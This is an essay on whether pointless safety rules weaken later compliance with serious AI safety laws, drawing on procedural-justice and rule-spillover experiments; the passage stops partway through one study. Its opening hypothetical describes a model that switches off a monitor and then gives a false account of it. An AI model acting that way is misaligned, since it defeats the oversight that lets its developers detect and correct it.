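# Does regulatory theater weaken later compliance with serious AI safety rules?

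## The claim, its terms and the five steps it depends on

Regulatory theater consists of rules or official procedures that display concern for safety but do little to reduce risk. Critics usually complain that it is wasteful. Some in the debate over artificial intelligence also argue that firms and engineers who first meet safety rules they see as pointless will comply less with later rules that matter. This causal claim matters for policy because governments have started to regulate the most capable AI systems with fairly light duties and may add heavier ones.

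A hypothetical engineer at an AI company fills in a long risk form before every training run. Nobody has ever replied to one, and nothing happened when she left half the boxes empty. A year later, a new law requires the company to tell the state within fifteen days if one of its models deceptively subverts the company's controls. The company can report only what its staff notice and pass on. The engineer finds a log in which a model appears to have switched off a monitor and then given a false account of it. It may be a bug, and raising it will mean a week of meetings. If the claim is right, the year of filling in forms that drew no response makes her somewhat more likely to close the log without reporting it.

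Her employer is a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which models count. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's law covers companies that have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, while the European Union's safety requirements start at 10²⁵ for models on its market. Both already apply, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers that have published a safety framework, which is an account of how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Such frameworks began as voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required at the time. Pointless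 paperwork could therefore come from a legislature, a regulator or the engineer's own management.

Anthropic has voiced this worry more than once. In *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), it wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the prevention of catastrophic risk was "a link forming" between necessary regulation and "burdensome or illogical rules". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that overly prescriptive laws could amount to "safety theater", provoke a backlash and make safety legislation "look silly". Neither text offers evidence that this happens, and a regulated company has an obvious interest in light regulation. That interest doesn't fully explain these warnings, since by June 2026 Amodei was asking, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to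 block the release of dangerous models.

These warnings combine harms that work in different ways. One is political backlash, in which voters and legislators lose patience and the serious rule never passes. Another is displaced effort. In Amodei's hypothetical example, requirements of little importance take up 95% of a company's compliance work, which would leave too few resources for the important work even if everyone respected it. The claim examined here, which is narrower than either, is that staff will follow a serious rule less because of their experience with earlier rules, even when the rule is in force and they have time to follow it.

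### What counts as theater

The idea of regulatory theater comes from security theater. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2009), in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?*, applied that phrase to measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. His example is the guard in an office lobby who checks photo ID, although nobody has explained how having a card makes a visitor harmless. Red tape is a closely related concept in public administration. Pérez (2022), in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration*, traces most empirical work on red tape to Barry Bozeman's 1993 definition of it as rules that remain in force and impose a compliance burden but do nothing for their intended purpose. The two concepts overlap, but red tape has to be a burden, and showing a card in a lobby takes only seconds. Theater has to display concern to somebody, which a forgotten internal form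 may not do.

A serious rule, at the other end, is one that substantially lowers the chance or size of a major harm when followed. Many rules fall somewhere in between. A serious rule that everybody ignores is still serious by this definition, but the remedy for it is different from the remedy for theater.

An unjust rule may work. If a state imposed strict security duties on every frontier developer except a politically connected one, the duties would still make the other companies' models harder to steal. Anger at unfairness differs from boredom with futility, so findings about one should be applied to the other with caution, though in practice the two are hard to separate. LSE (2024), a London School of Economics blog article, argues that contention over red tape is less about the number of rules than about politics, because rules reflect who won a dispute and the losers experience them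 as a threat. Some rules that engineers call pointless may be ones their side argued against.

People make a similar mistake about burden. The EU's code of practice for AI developers recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. That delay is expensive, but evaluators may well find a danger during it. Some scholarship makes the mistake easier. One definition of red tape that Pérez collects, from 2005, depends only on whether burdensome procedures have negative effects on an organization's performance. A safety rule that made an AI company lose a month's lead over its competitors could qualify as red tape under that definition even if it prevented a disaster.

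Critics also use "theater" for useful measures that lack enforcement. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* applied it to an American scheme under which leading developers submit new models for government review before release, because companies can decline to take part. A statute could make participation compulsory without changing the review itself. But if the reviewers can't find dangerous capabilities and act on them, compulsion would only produce more ineffective reviews.

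Symbolic compliance is harder to tell apart from theater, because the two feel identical to people inside the firm. The term means adopting the documents and offices a rule requires without changing the practice it was meant to change. It is something a firm does, and the rule itself may be good. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from across Australian construction, including contractors, regulators and union officials, and heard clear examples. One union representative pointed out that the regulation requires a written method statement only for high-risk work, yet firms had extended theirs to cover parking the car and walking to the gate. An employers' representative described statements of 60 to 90 pages that no one reads, and a separate card that firms had added for workers to complete. Repealing the regulation would be a poor way to fix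 this. But workers have little reason to care who invented the card, and an engineer at an AI company may well blame the law for a form that her own legal department designed.

### Hard cases

Some documentation helps only an outside auditor. Bozeman used the term "stakeholder red tape" for rules that serve no purpose a given group values. The engineer's risk form might be an example. It tells her nothing, but an auditor with a year's worth of forms might discover that no team had ever tested a particular failure. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022), cited in Dunham's *Failing to check the box*, lists several purposes for the risk cards that workers fill in before a task, including planning the work, making workers more heedful, collecting data about hazards and demonstrating due diligence. A card could fail to make anyone more careful and still produce useful data.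 Proof of due diligence alone protects the firm in a dispute but doesn't reduce the hazard. So the form isn't regulatory theater if an auditor's findings lead someone to change the work, even if filling it in seems futile to the engineer.

A disclosure duty can raise the same doubt over a longer period. California requires the larger frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A summary may change no decision this year, but Amodei argues for transparency laws on the grounds that the evidence they produce lets later legislation target risks that have turned out to be real. On that view, the duty's value is roughly the chance that someone acts on the evidence multiplied by the harm the action prevents. That chance is close to zero, and the duty is theater, if the officials who receive the summaries have neither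 the expertise to read them nor the power to respond. But the duty does reduce risk if the summaries shape a good law three years later, even though the people writing them could not foresee how they would be used.

A rule can also look pointless because it has worked. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every transfer of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and five years pass without a theft. The approvers will come to see the rule as a ritual. But the record would be just as clean if the rule were useless and no thief had ever tried. To find out whether the rule works, somebody has to compare the company with similar firms that lack it, count the attempts it stopped, or suspend it for a trial period. Lim and colleagues note that the effects of removing supposed clutter remain untested, and that firms risk losing something protective. Firms can also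 make the opposite mistake and keep what Bozeman calls "good rules gone bad". One contractor told Lim and colleagues of a company that installed live vehicle tracking and went on requiring its old journey form, without asking whether the form still added anything.

### Perceived and actual pointlessness

All three cases depend on the difference between what a rule does and what it appears to do. Whether a rule is theater depends on its effects, but whether it breeds disregard depends only on what people believe about those effects. The psychological claim therefore covers a serious rule that engineers mistake for paperwork, but not theater that convinces them. Convincing theater may still do other damage. A consultant in the construction study thought that workers on heavily documented sites felt safe because of the systems and stopped thinking.

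Repealing useless rules would therefore not fully solve the problem, since people can also come to believe a rule is pointless because of a lost political argument, a bad explanation or a clumsy internal procedure. A good explanation might convince them that a serious rule has a purpose, even if its text stayed the same.

Most measures of red tape, Pérez reports, come from surveys, chiefly of managers and their perceptions. Mary Feeney found in 2012 that the wording of such surveys changed the answers, and she suggested dropping the term "red tape" from them because it sounds negative. These surveys suit a claim about belief fairly well, but they provide little evidence of how much theater exists.

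### The five steps

Spelled out, the claim runs as follows:

1. Firms or engineers see some safety rules as pointless.
2. This lowers their compliance with those rules.
3. The loss spreads to other rules, an effect known as spillover.
4. It lasts until serious rules arrive, and it survives the visible difference between the old rules and the new.
5. It outweighs any gain from practice, compliance staff and proof that the state enforces its rules.

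Because the claim depends on all five steps, a reader who thinks each step has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole claim about a 17% chance.

The first step, that people find some rules pointless, is the easiest to establish. Interviews or neutrally worded surveys about named rules would confirm it, and it would be false if AI engineers mostly thought their rules sensible or barely noticed them. Opinions differ within a firm, and its lawyers may value a form that its engineers despise. Testimony from the industry is plentiful. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Such studies can record what practitioners think, but they are poorly suited to showing what those opinions cause,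 and every later step is about causes.

To test whether people comply less with the pointless rule itself, researchers would need to compare rules that are equally burdensome but differ in apparent purpose, or people who receive the same rule with and without a convincing reason. Burden is the main thing to hold constant. A contractor in the Australian interviews described workers who skip a form because approval takes two days and the job takes half an hour, and such workers might skip it even if they believed in it. Monitoring can also hide the effect. The engineer may complete every box because her manager checks, even if she despises the exercise, so the most useful evidence is what people do when nobody is looking. Equal compliance when the burden is the same and nobody is looking would count heavily against the step.

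A correlation isn't enough to show spillover, because careless people may dislike rules in general and break many of them without any rule affecting another. A good test would randomly assign some people to a pointless rule and others to a sensible rule or none, then observe how they all behave under a separate rule. Worse behavior in the pointless-rule group would support the claim. No difference, in a study large enough to detect one, would undercut it, and better behavior would suggest the opposite effect. One contractor expressed the spillover idea when telling Lim and colleagues that clutter harms "the brand of health and safety", but this is only the opinion of someone with experience of the industry.

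Testing whether the effect persists requires a gap in time and a contrast between the two rules, and an hour-long experiment has neither. In the engineer's case, the reporting duty comes a year after the form and is very different from it. The form is filed away, while failure to report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The most useful study would follow firms with and without a history of trivial regulation as both come under the same serious rule. If the difference in compliance fades within months, or disappears once people learn what the new rule is for, early theater does much less harm than claimed.

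The last step concerns the net effect on compliance, which can't be judged from attitudes alone. An engineer who has spent a year on useless forms knows which office at her company receives them, and the company has hired people to run that office. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* argues that weak rules can also have wider benefits. Published safety tests and whistleblower protections make it more likely that alarming AI behavior comes to light, and modest laws may make politicians readier to pass strong ones. Those benefits matter to whether weak rules are worthwhile overall, but the claim here is only about how well firms comply with a serious rule when it comes. A company with a history of trivial rules could have more cynical engineers than its rivals and still report more of its dangerous incidents, because it has the staff and the habit of reporting. In that case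 the claim would fail even if every earlier step were true.

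## Does seeing a rule as pointless reduce compliance with that rule?

The engineer in the earlier example thinks her risk form is useless. Whether that leads her to neglect it depends on why she would otherwise fill it in. Her opinion of the form may hardly matter if she complies because her manager checks, because everyone on her team does, or because it is the rule. It matters a great deal if she only puts effort into work she can see is useful. Most research on obedience is about motives like these, and only a few studies come close to measuring the effect of seeing a rule as pointless.

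### Why people obey

The best-known theory comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler, who argues in *Obeying the Law in America* that people obey the law mainly because they see the legal process as fair and consistent with their own values. In his account, threats work only for a short time, and they signal distrust to people who might otherwise have helped the authorities.

Two motives do most of the work in the theory. One is personal morality, which keeps most people from robbing shops whatever the law says. The other is legitimacy, the belief that an authority deserves obedience, and it can lead people to obey a law they disagree with. Authorities earn legitimacy largely through fair treatment, or procedural justice. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, list six elements of it:

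- **Voice:** people can give their side, and the authority considers it.
- **Consistency:** the authority acts the same way toward different people and at different times.
- **Impartiality:** it decides on the facts and without bias.
- **Accuracy:** it uses an open, objective procedure and the best information available.
- **Correctability:** people can appeal to somebody else to put mistakes right.
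- **Ethicality:** it treats people with respect.

In Tyler's theory, fair treatment matters more than the outcome. A driver fined by an officer who listened may come away with more respect for the police than a driver who was insulted but not fined. Fair treatment shows people that the group values them as members, which makes them more willing to meet its expectations.

People can judge the legitimacy of an authority separately from that of its individual rules. An engineer may respect California's legislature and still think one of its reporting duties is a waste of time. Tyler's theory is mostly about the authority's legitimacy, which is useful largely because it leads people to obey rules they would not have chosen. So the theory doesn't imply that everyone will ignore a rule they find useless, but it does imply that such a rule has less support. Few people feel guilty about leaving a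 useless form blank, so compliance has to rest on the legitimacy of whoever issued it.

Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, examined whether fair treatment still works when people doubt the law itself. They used survey data from three settings: taxation, social security and law enforcement. Fair treatment turned out to matter more for compliance among people who questioned the legitimacy of the law than among people who accepted it. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its simplest form is:

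compliance = *a* + *b* × fairness + *c* × belief in the law + *d* × (fairness × belief in the law)

The finding means *d* is negative. One more unit of fairness changes compliance by *b* + *d* × belief, which shrinks as belief rises. Likewise, one more unit of belief changes compliance by *c* + *d* × fairness, so doubts about a law should reduce compliance less where the authority treats people well. If an AI company answered the engineer's questions about her form and let her contest it, her low opinion of the form might therefore reduce her compliance less. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, used repeated surveys of tax offenders, and of people with a recent police encounter, to study those who resist or dismiss authority. She again found that fair treatment can promote compliance.

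This supports the idea that people's opinions of a law affect whether they obey it, but the people who questioned these laws may have thought them unjust rather than pointless. Pointless rules and bad treatment also tend to occur together. Nobody ever replied to the engineer's forms, so she has to follow a useless rule and has no say in it. A survey of people like her could not easily show which of the two made them less willing to comply.

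### Whether the link is causal

Walters and Bolger (2019), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies containing 95 samples and 196 effect sizes. Overall, people who reported fair treatment tended to see the authorities as more legitimate, and people who saw the authorities as more legitimate tended to comply more. Fَairness was also directly linked to compliance, but that link was fairly weak and was not statistically significant in the studies that followed people over time. The link between legitimacy and compliance held up in those studies. Results varied widely, and one group of samples showed modest signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones.

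Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep doubt how Tyler's followers interpret such correlations. In a 2017 essay, they argued that research had not established that fair treatment by the police makes citizens more law-abiding. They reached a similar conclusion after reviewing newer evidence in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). Causation may run the other way. People who already respect the police may describe as fair an encounter that others would call rude, and people who keep the law may have more pleasant encounters. Nagin and Telep value fair treatment for its own sake but predict only modest effects on compliance. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher also sees little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly will substantially improve public cooperation.

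The same objection applies with some force to perceived pointlessness. An engineer who habitually leaves boxes blank on a form has a good motive to decide that the form is useless, because otherwise she would have to think badly of herself. A survey would then find that people who call a rule pointless comply less with it, even if their opinion had caused none of the noncompliance.

Defenders of the theory have replied with better designs. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner et al., 2019) addressed the objection of reverse causation by placing an experimental scenario inside a survey that followed the same people over time. This design can separate the effect of the treatment in the scenario from respondents' existing views of the police, but a scenario can't show how people behave when a real officer stops them. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (Mazerolle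 et al., 2013) reviewed police programs that tried to treat citizens more fairly. The programs improved compliance and cooperation but not belief in the legitimacy of the police. So fair treatment may improve compliance, but partly by a route other than the one Tyler proposed.

A tax experiment in Australia is a cleaner test of how treatment by a regulator affects compliance. Researchers randomly sent 2,052 taxpayers who had missed a filing deadline either the standard reminder or one of two letters that applied principles of fairness, such as giving information and showing respect. Significantly more people complied after being sent the fairer letters. The tax law was the same for everyone and the letters were assigned at random, so people's prior opinions of the law can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a regulator's manner affects compliance, but weaker evidence that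 explaining a rule's purpose does, because courtesy may have had as much effect as explanation.

### Obeying an arbitrary rule

A more direct test is to give people a rule with no apparent use and see whether they follow it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) did this in experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them American online workers. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, but also made clear that participants could go at any time and would earn the most by hurrying. They faced no punishment for going early, and doing so harmed nobody else.

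Between 55% and 70% of people waited, which meant giving up about half of what they could have earned. When participants went straight into the task, 70% waited, compared with 58% when they first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them. When a cross replaced the traffic light, 60% waited, so habits learned on real roads don't explain much of the result.

In the researchers' CRISP framework, conformity to rules (C) depends on respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), meaning concern for others. They varied the experiment to see what each motive contributed.

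| Motive | How the researchers isolated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for rules | Counted people who would wait whatever others did or thought | About 23% of participants |
| Social expectations | Varied how many others obeyed, or disapproved of disobedience | A rise of 20 to 23 points from the lowest to the highest level |
| Concern for others | Made jumping the light cancel a $1 donation to the Red Cross | A rise from 55% to 61% |
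| Weak incentive | Added a 10% chance of losing all earnings for jumping | Almost no change, at 62% |
| Strong incentive | Raised that chance to 90% | A rise from 62% to 78% |

The Red Cross version is the most useful test of whether pointlessness reduces compliance. The wait, its cost and the absence of any penalty all stayed the same, but obeying now benefited the charity. Compliance rose by 6.8 points, from 55% when obeying helped no one, so the donation persuaded only a small share of those who would otherwise have broken the rule. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly six points either way, so the true gain could be close to nothing or as high as 13 points.

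The donation may have raised unconditional compliance more than overall compliance. The share of people who would wait regardless of what others did or thought rose from about a quarter to 39%, though Gächter and colleagues estimated this from smaller groups of about 150. This difference could matter in an office, where people see one another's habits. When participants could watch the recorded moves of earlier players, a single rule-breaker lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. If all six players they watched broke the rule, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw no other players. Some of the effect remained in a later round that participants played alone. People might therefore complete a useless form for years while everyone on their team does, but compliance could fall substantially once a few openly stop.

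Repetition by itself did not reduce compliance in this setting. People who played three rounds alone, after the questions about earnings, waited 50% of the time in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. But three rounds take only about a minute, so the result may not apply to the engineer, who has had a year of repetition.

The traffic light and the form also differ in more important ways. A rule can be arbitrary without seeming pointless, because participants may well assume that the experimenter has a reason for it. Only about 60 cents was at stake. Participants also can't wait for a light more or less carefully, but the engineer can tick every box on the form without thinking, and this would still count as full compliance if only completed forms were counted. If pointlessness mainly reduces the care people take, experiments of this kind will miss most of its effect.

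Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, tested whether compliance with an arbitrary rule depends on who makes it. Between May 2024 and April 2025, 8,340 Americans watched 20 coins vanish one by one from a screen. They could stop the loss at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. When the rule came from the experimenter, 57.8% obeyed, compared with 52.6% when it came from a supporter of their own party and 52.3% when it came from a supporter of the opposing party. Political hostility toward the rule-maker made almost no difference, even in an election year.

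In a pilot study of 291 people, only about 25% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said they would have set this rule themselves, yet more than half of the main sample obeyed it. This suggests that many will follow a rule they wouldn't have written, though people can decline to impose a rule without thinking it pointless.

Compliance was somewhat more clearly linked to how participants felt about the rule-maker. It was 55.7% among those who felt close to the rule-maker and 50.3% among those who felt distant. Suri and colleagues did not assign these feelings at random, and participants reported them after the task, so some may have felt more distant because they had just broken that person's rule.

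By contrast, in an experiment reported by the labor economics institute IZA, almost 1,300 supporters and opponents of Donald Trump complied significantly less with identical rules when political opponents had imposed them. Participants tended to think that the opponents wanted to harm or control them, and the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for that suspicion. The effect was strongest in tasks about generosity and patience. People may suspect a motive more readily behind rules for such choices than behind a sign on a screen. If so, AI engineers may tolerate a rule they consider merely useless but resist one they believe is meant to hurt their company.

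### Managers and regulators

These experiments leave out employers, careers and inspectors. Rorie and colleagues came closer to corporate life by surveying American professionals who had environmental responsibilities at work. They wrote to 7,292 people, and 717 logged in, about 12% of those who could have received the letter. Each respondent read up to three scenarios about a manager and estimated the chance that they would act as the manager did. Of the 1,465 usable responses, 879 concerned offenses, in which the manager ignored a regulator's order to comply, ignored the labeling rules for hazardous waste, or released a toxic substance into local water at three times the permitted level.

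Of the survey's questions about law, the closest to whether a rule seems pointless was how adequate respondents thought the relevant law was. Their answers did not predict any type of offending. Respondents who believed that people should obey a law even when it conflicts with their own sense of right were less willing to ignore the compliance order, but that belief made no detectable difference to the other two offenses. Rorie and colleagues suggest that legitimacy matters more when a company is already dealing directly with a regulator, as it is once an order has arrived.

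The null result for adequacy is fairly weak evidence. A respondent could call a law inadequate because it achieves nothing or because it is too lenient, and those opinions might push behavior in opposite directions. The analysis of each offense also used only about 200 responses to estimate the effects of some 30 factors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers advise caution about those results.

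Rorie and colleagues also asked respondents how likely the manager's conduct was to endanger human lives, which may be a better measure. When the researchers analyzed the three offenses together, respondents who saw more danger were less willing to offend. Respondents were also more willing to ignore the order than to mislabel waste or release toxins, which the researchers connect to the more direct harm that the latter two can do. These professionals seem to have cared less about the quality of the law than about what would happen if they broke it. A manager who thinks that breaking a rule would harm nobody lacks that reason to obey, which is roughly what the claim about pointless rules predicts.

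A supervisor's request made respondents more willing both to break the law and to do more than it required. At an AI company, a manager's opinion of a risk form might therefore affect an engineer's compliance more than the engineer's own opinion does.

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) used inspectors' ratings of what organizations had actually done, which the American survey lacked. In 1987 the Australian government began taking over nursing home inspections and introduced 31 new standards, covering matters from health care to residents' privacy. Inspectors rated 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers asked the homes' directors how fair the process had been and then checked whether compliance had improved.

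Neither a combined measure of fairness nor fear of sanctions predicted improvement. The only element of fairness that did was control, the directors' sense that they had been able to express their views and that inspectors had taken notice. Homes also improved more when their inspectors habitually gave praise. Independent inspectors agreed very closely when they rated the same homes, which makes it less likely that the link with control arose because persuasive directors talked inspectors into better ratings.

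Fair treatment made directors more satisfied with the program, with a correlation of 0.54. One of the four questions used to measure satisfaction was whether monitoring had failed to make residents any better off, which is close to asking whether it was pointless. Satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.15 with compliance at the second inspection, which means it accounted for about 2% of the variation in compliance between homes. Even that small correlation may exist because good ratings gave directors a reason to like the program.

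Interviews suggest stronger reactions. The head of a nursing home trade association in one American state told the researchers that owners who resent a fine pay it by cutting spending on meat and eggs, and blame the bureaucrats. Other field studies of companies contain many reports that perceived unfairness weakened commitment to comply. Directors of the Australian homes may have had little to resent. On average, they agreed with the inspectors on 28.5 of the 31 ratings, so Makkai and Braithwaite warn that fairness could matter more where opinions of the regulator vary more. That warning applies to AI companies, whose staff disagree sharply about which rules are worth having.

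### How much compliance a pointless rule loses

Seeing a rule as pointless probably does make individuals less likely to comply with it, but the direct effect looks modest. Compliance in the traffic-light experiment was about one-ninth lower without the donation. The effect could be larger for the engineer, who can see colleagues skipping the form, may suspect the motives of whoever wrote it, and can fill it in without thinking. It could also be smaller, because she answers to a manager and has a career to protect.

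It remains unproven that managers comply less with rules they see as pointless. Neither business study measured perceived pointlessness directly, and neither could rule out a moderate effect. The link between perceived danger and willingness to offend is the best sign that a rule's purpose matters to managers. It also suggests that a manager who dismisses a labeling rule may not dismiss a rule against dumping toxins, because the harm from dumping is obvious.

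If seeing a form as useless lowers compliance with that form by only a few percentage points, it is unlikely to make an engineer much less willing to report a deceptive model. A large effect on reporting would require the form to change more than her opinion of it, such as her respect for the company or the state behind both rules.

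## Does disrespect for one rule spread to others?

A useless form could make an engineer less likely to follow other rules in two main ways. She might lose respect for whoever issued it and take their other rules less seriously. Or she might see colleagues skip the form without consequence, start skipping it herself and carry the habit into other duties. Researchers have tested both routes in experiments, but with unjust laws and dishonest strangers rather than useless forms.

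### Unjust laws and unrelated offenses

Critics of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s and early 1930s, feared that a law so widely broken was weakening respect for all other laws. The American law professor Janice Nadler called this idea the flouting thesis in *Flouting the Law* (2005). According to the thesis, people who see one law as unjust become more willing to break unrelated ones. Nadler found that many judges and scholars had assumed this but nobody had tested it, so she ran three experiments.

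In the first, 98 undergraduates each read six newspaper stories. Three were filler, and the other three described laws on seizing property, taxing the middle class and letting landlords search apartments without a warrant. Half the students read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and half read versions that stressed the harm. In what looked like a separate study, a different experimenter then asked the students how likely they were, from 0% to 100%, to commit eight offenses, including illegal parking, copying software, eating food in a grocery store without paying and driving drunk.

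Students who had read about unjust laws rated themselves more likely to break the law. The gap between the groups was a modest 0.41 standard deviations, with a p-value just under 0.05. Because there were so few students, the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 0.8. Software copying was the only single offense with a statistically significant gap, though parking, grocery snacks and stolen office supplies came close. Drunk driving, the most serious offense on the list, showed no clear change, but few students would have admitted to it either way.

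Every group in Nadler's study read about laws, so the gap could mean either that unjust laws made students less law-abiding or that just laws made them more so. Her pilot test slightly favors the first explanation, because students in it rated the supposedly just laws only 5.05 on average on a nine-point scale of justice, compared with 2.95 for the unjust versions.

Her second experiment measured a decision rather than a prediction. She showed 228 students a television report about David Cash, who saw a friend seize a seven-year-old girl in a Nevada casino and walked away. The friend then raped and murdered her. Half the students read that Cash had gone to prison for a year, and the other half read that he had gone unpunished. All the students then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart. Because he had two earlier felonies, he would get life in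 prison if convicted. The judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so a juror who voted "not guilty" was refusing to follow the law.

The Cash story made no overall difference. About 43% of students acquitted the man after the unjust outcome and 41% after the just one (p = 0.66). Nadler then analyzed women and men separately. Women acquitted more often after the unjust outcome than after the just one (46% versus 32%), while men acquitted less often (38% versus 57%). She hadn't predicted this, and researchers who divide up their data after a null result often find some pattern by chance. The split is therefore weak support, though it is a reason to run another experiment.

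Nadler ran another experiment with 149 adults recruited online. This time both men and women behaved as the thesis predicts: 39% acquitted after reading about the unjust outcome and 16% after reading about the just one. Among people who had read nothing about Cash, 24% acquitted, and neither of the other groups differed clearly from them. So this experiment also can't show how much of the gap arose because the unjust outcome raised acquittals and how much because the just outcome lowered them.

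The verdicts have another explanation. Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) point out in *The Disutility of Injustice* that people who read the unjust version also rated the homeless man as less guilty. The story may have changed their idea of what deserves punishment without reducing their respect for the law. Someone who has just learned that Cash walked free may find it grotesque to jail a man for life over a shopping cart. The verdicts are also weak evidence about an engineer who closes a log to avoid a week of meetings, because a juror who defies a harsh law out of mercy has a different motive.

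### Borrowed pens and coin flips

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, studied small acts of dishonesty for personal gain. They first surveyed students and selected those who firmly supported legal abortion and saw the issue as central to their morals. A week later, these students read about a doctor on trial for an illegal late-term abortion. The researchers randomly varied whether the jury convicted him and whether the trial was fair or rigged against him. At the end, the students had to return a borrowed pen, which the researchers had secretly numbered in ink visible only under ultraviolet light.

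After a conviction, 25% of the students with firm pro-choice beliefs kept the pen, compared with 4% of the others. After an acquittal, none of them kept it, compared with 15% of the others. These percentages come from very few people. After the conviction, three of 12 students and one of 28 kept the pen, so the difference would not have been significant if one of the three had returned it.

Neither the rigged trial nor anger at the verdict had a detectable effect on theft. Students without strong convictions on abortion also rated the guilty verdict as less fair than the acquittal, but they were no more likely to take a pen after it. Theft increased only when the verdict violated a student's moral convictions.

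In a second experiment, 108 adults wrote about somebody else's immoral act, a frustrating task or an ordinary Tuesday. They then flipped a coin in private, knowing that tails would let them earn up to $2 more. Of those who recalled an immoral act, 76% reported tails, compared with 63% of those who recalled a frustration and 61% of the rest. Only the first figure was significantly above the 50% expected from honest reports. But Mullen and Nadler compared each group with 50%, not with each other, and in groups of about 35 people a gap between 76% and 61% could easily be due to chance. The immoral act also didn't have to involve a law or an authority. If recalling a friend's adultery makes people cheat, that is better evidence that people follow bad examples than that they have lost respect for a rule-maker.

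Nadler's first experiment and both comparisons of missing pens had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. Small studies that barely pass the 0.05 threshold tend to exaggerate the true effect, so these effects would probably be smaller in larger samples.

### The moral credibility of criminal law

Robinson and colleagues theorize that injustice might spread in this way because criminal law influences people partly through its moral credibility, meaning its reputation for punishing what deserves punishment. People know that murder is wrong without a statute, but when they can't tell whether an act is harmful, they may take its illegality as a sign that it is, provided they trust the law's judgment. A run of unjust sentences would therefore weaken the law's influence most in borderline cases.

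To test this, the researchers asked 59 adults to rate, on a nine-point scale, how much they agreed with statements about what they would do in various situations. The participants then read about seven real cases whose outcomes differed sharply from what most people consider fair. Five offenders had received sentences that seemed far too harsh, and two had escaped punishment. The participants then rated the same statements again as if they lived under a justice system that produced such results. Their willingness to go back and pay after accidentally driving away from a gas station fell from 7.05 to 5.69, and their willingness to report someone who had taken an arrowhead from a historic site fell from 5.93 to 5.14.

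People who answer the same questions twice may guess that the researchers expect a change. A second study avoided this by randomly assigning 207 people to either the seven unjust cases or seven cases with more ordinary sentences, and asking the questions only once. Six of the eight answers differed as predicted. Willingness to report the arrowhead averaged 4.95 after the unjust cases and 5.65 after the ordinary ones. The difference in willingness to report a neighbor who kept too many dogs was not statistically significant.

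These questions about reporting are closer to the engineer's situation than anything in Nadler's experiments. Her log is also a borderline case, because she can't tell whether the model deceived anyone or merely malfunctioned. If she trusts that the law requires reports only on things that matter, she has a reason to report the log despite her doubts, but she loses that reason if she has learned from a year of useless forms that the authorities ask for everything.

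The studies have considerable drawbacks. Participants predicted their own behavior in an imaginary country, and four other questions in the first study, reported only in a footnote, showed no change. Fear could also explain some of the results. The gas station question mentioned a possible penalty for going back, and Robinson and colleagues accept that people may avoid a justice system that punishes unpredictably. Forms that never draw a response would not cause this fear.

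Robinson and colleagues also describe a 2003 dissertation by Erich Greene, whose participants said they would cooperate less with the police after reading about cases that offended their sense of justice. These studies agree, which gives the flouting thesis some support. But they used different materials and questions, and none repeats Nadler's first experiment on a larger sample, which would be the best check on its borderline result.

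### Copying people who break rules

The second route is imitation, which requires no opinion about the law. Rule-breaking spreads easily among people who face the same rule. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (2025), Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues gave 7,033 online workers a rule about which branch of a Y-shaped maze to take and a strong incentive to take the other one. Most obeyed, but seeing others break the rule led more people to break it, and it made no difference whether the rule-breakers belonged to the participant's own group. An engineer might therefore copy colleagues she has little in common with. But the experiment had only one rule, so it can't show whether disobedience spreads from one rule to another.

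Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, tested exactly that. In their laboratory, a first group of people saw six dice on a screen, one of them marked, and had to report the marked number. They received that number in euros, so lying paid. Each of 278 later participants saw one earlier player's report, true or false, and then did one of three tasks:

- **Dice:** the same task as the earlier player.
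- **Dots:** saying which half of a screen held more dots, when the wrong answer often paid more.
- **Traffic lights:** waiting at five red lights while losing money every second.

About 50 other students rated how different each rule was from the dice rule. They rated the dots rule as more similar to it than the traffic light rule, presumably because the dots and dice rules both demand a truthful report.

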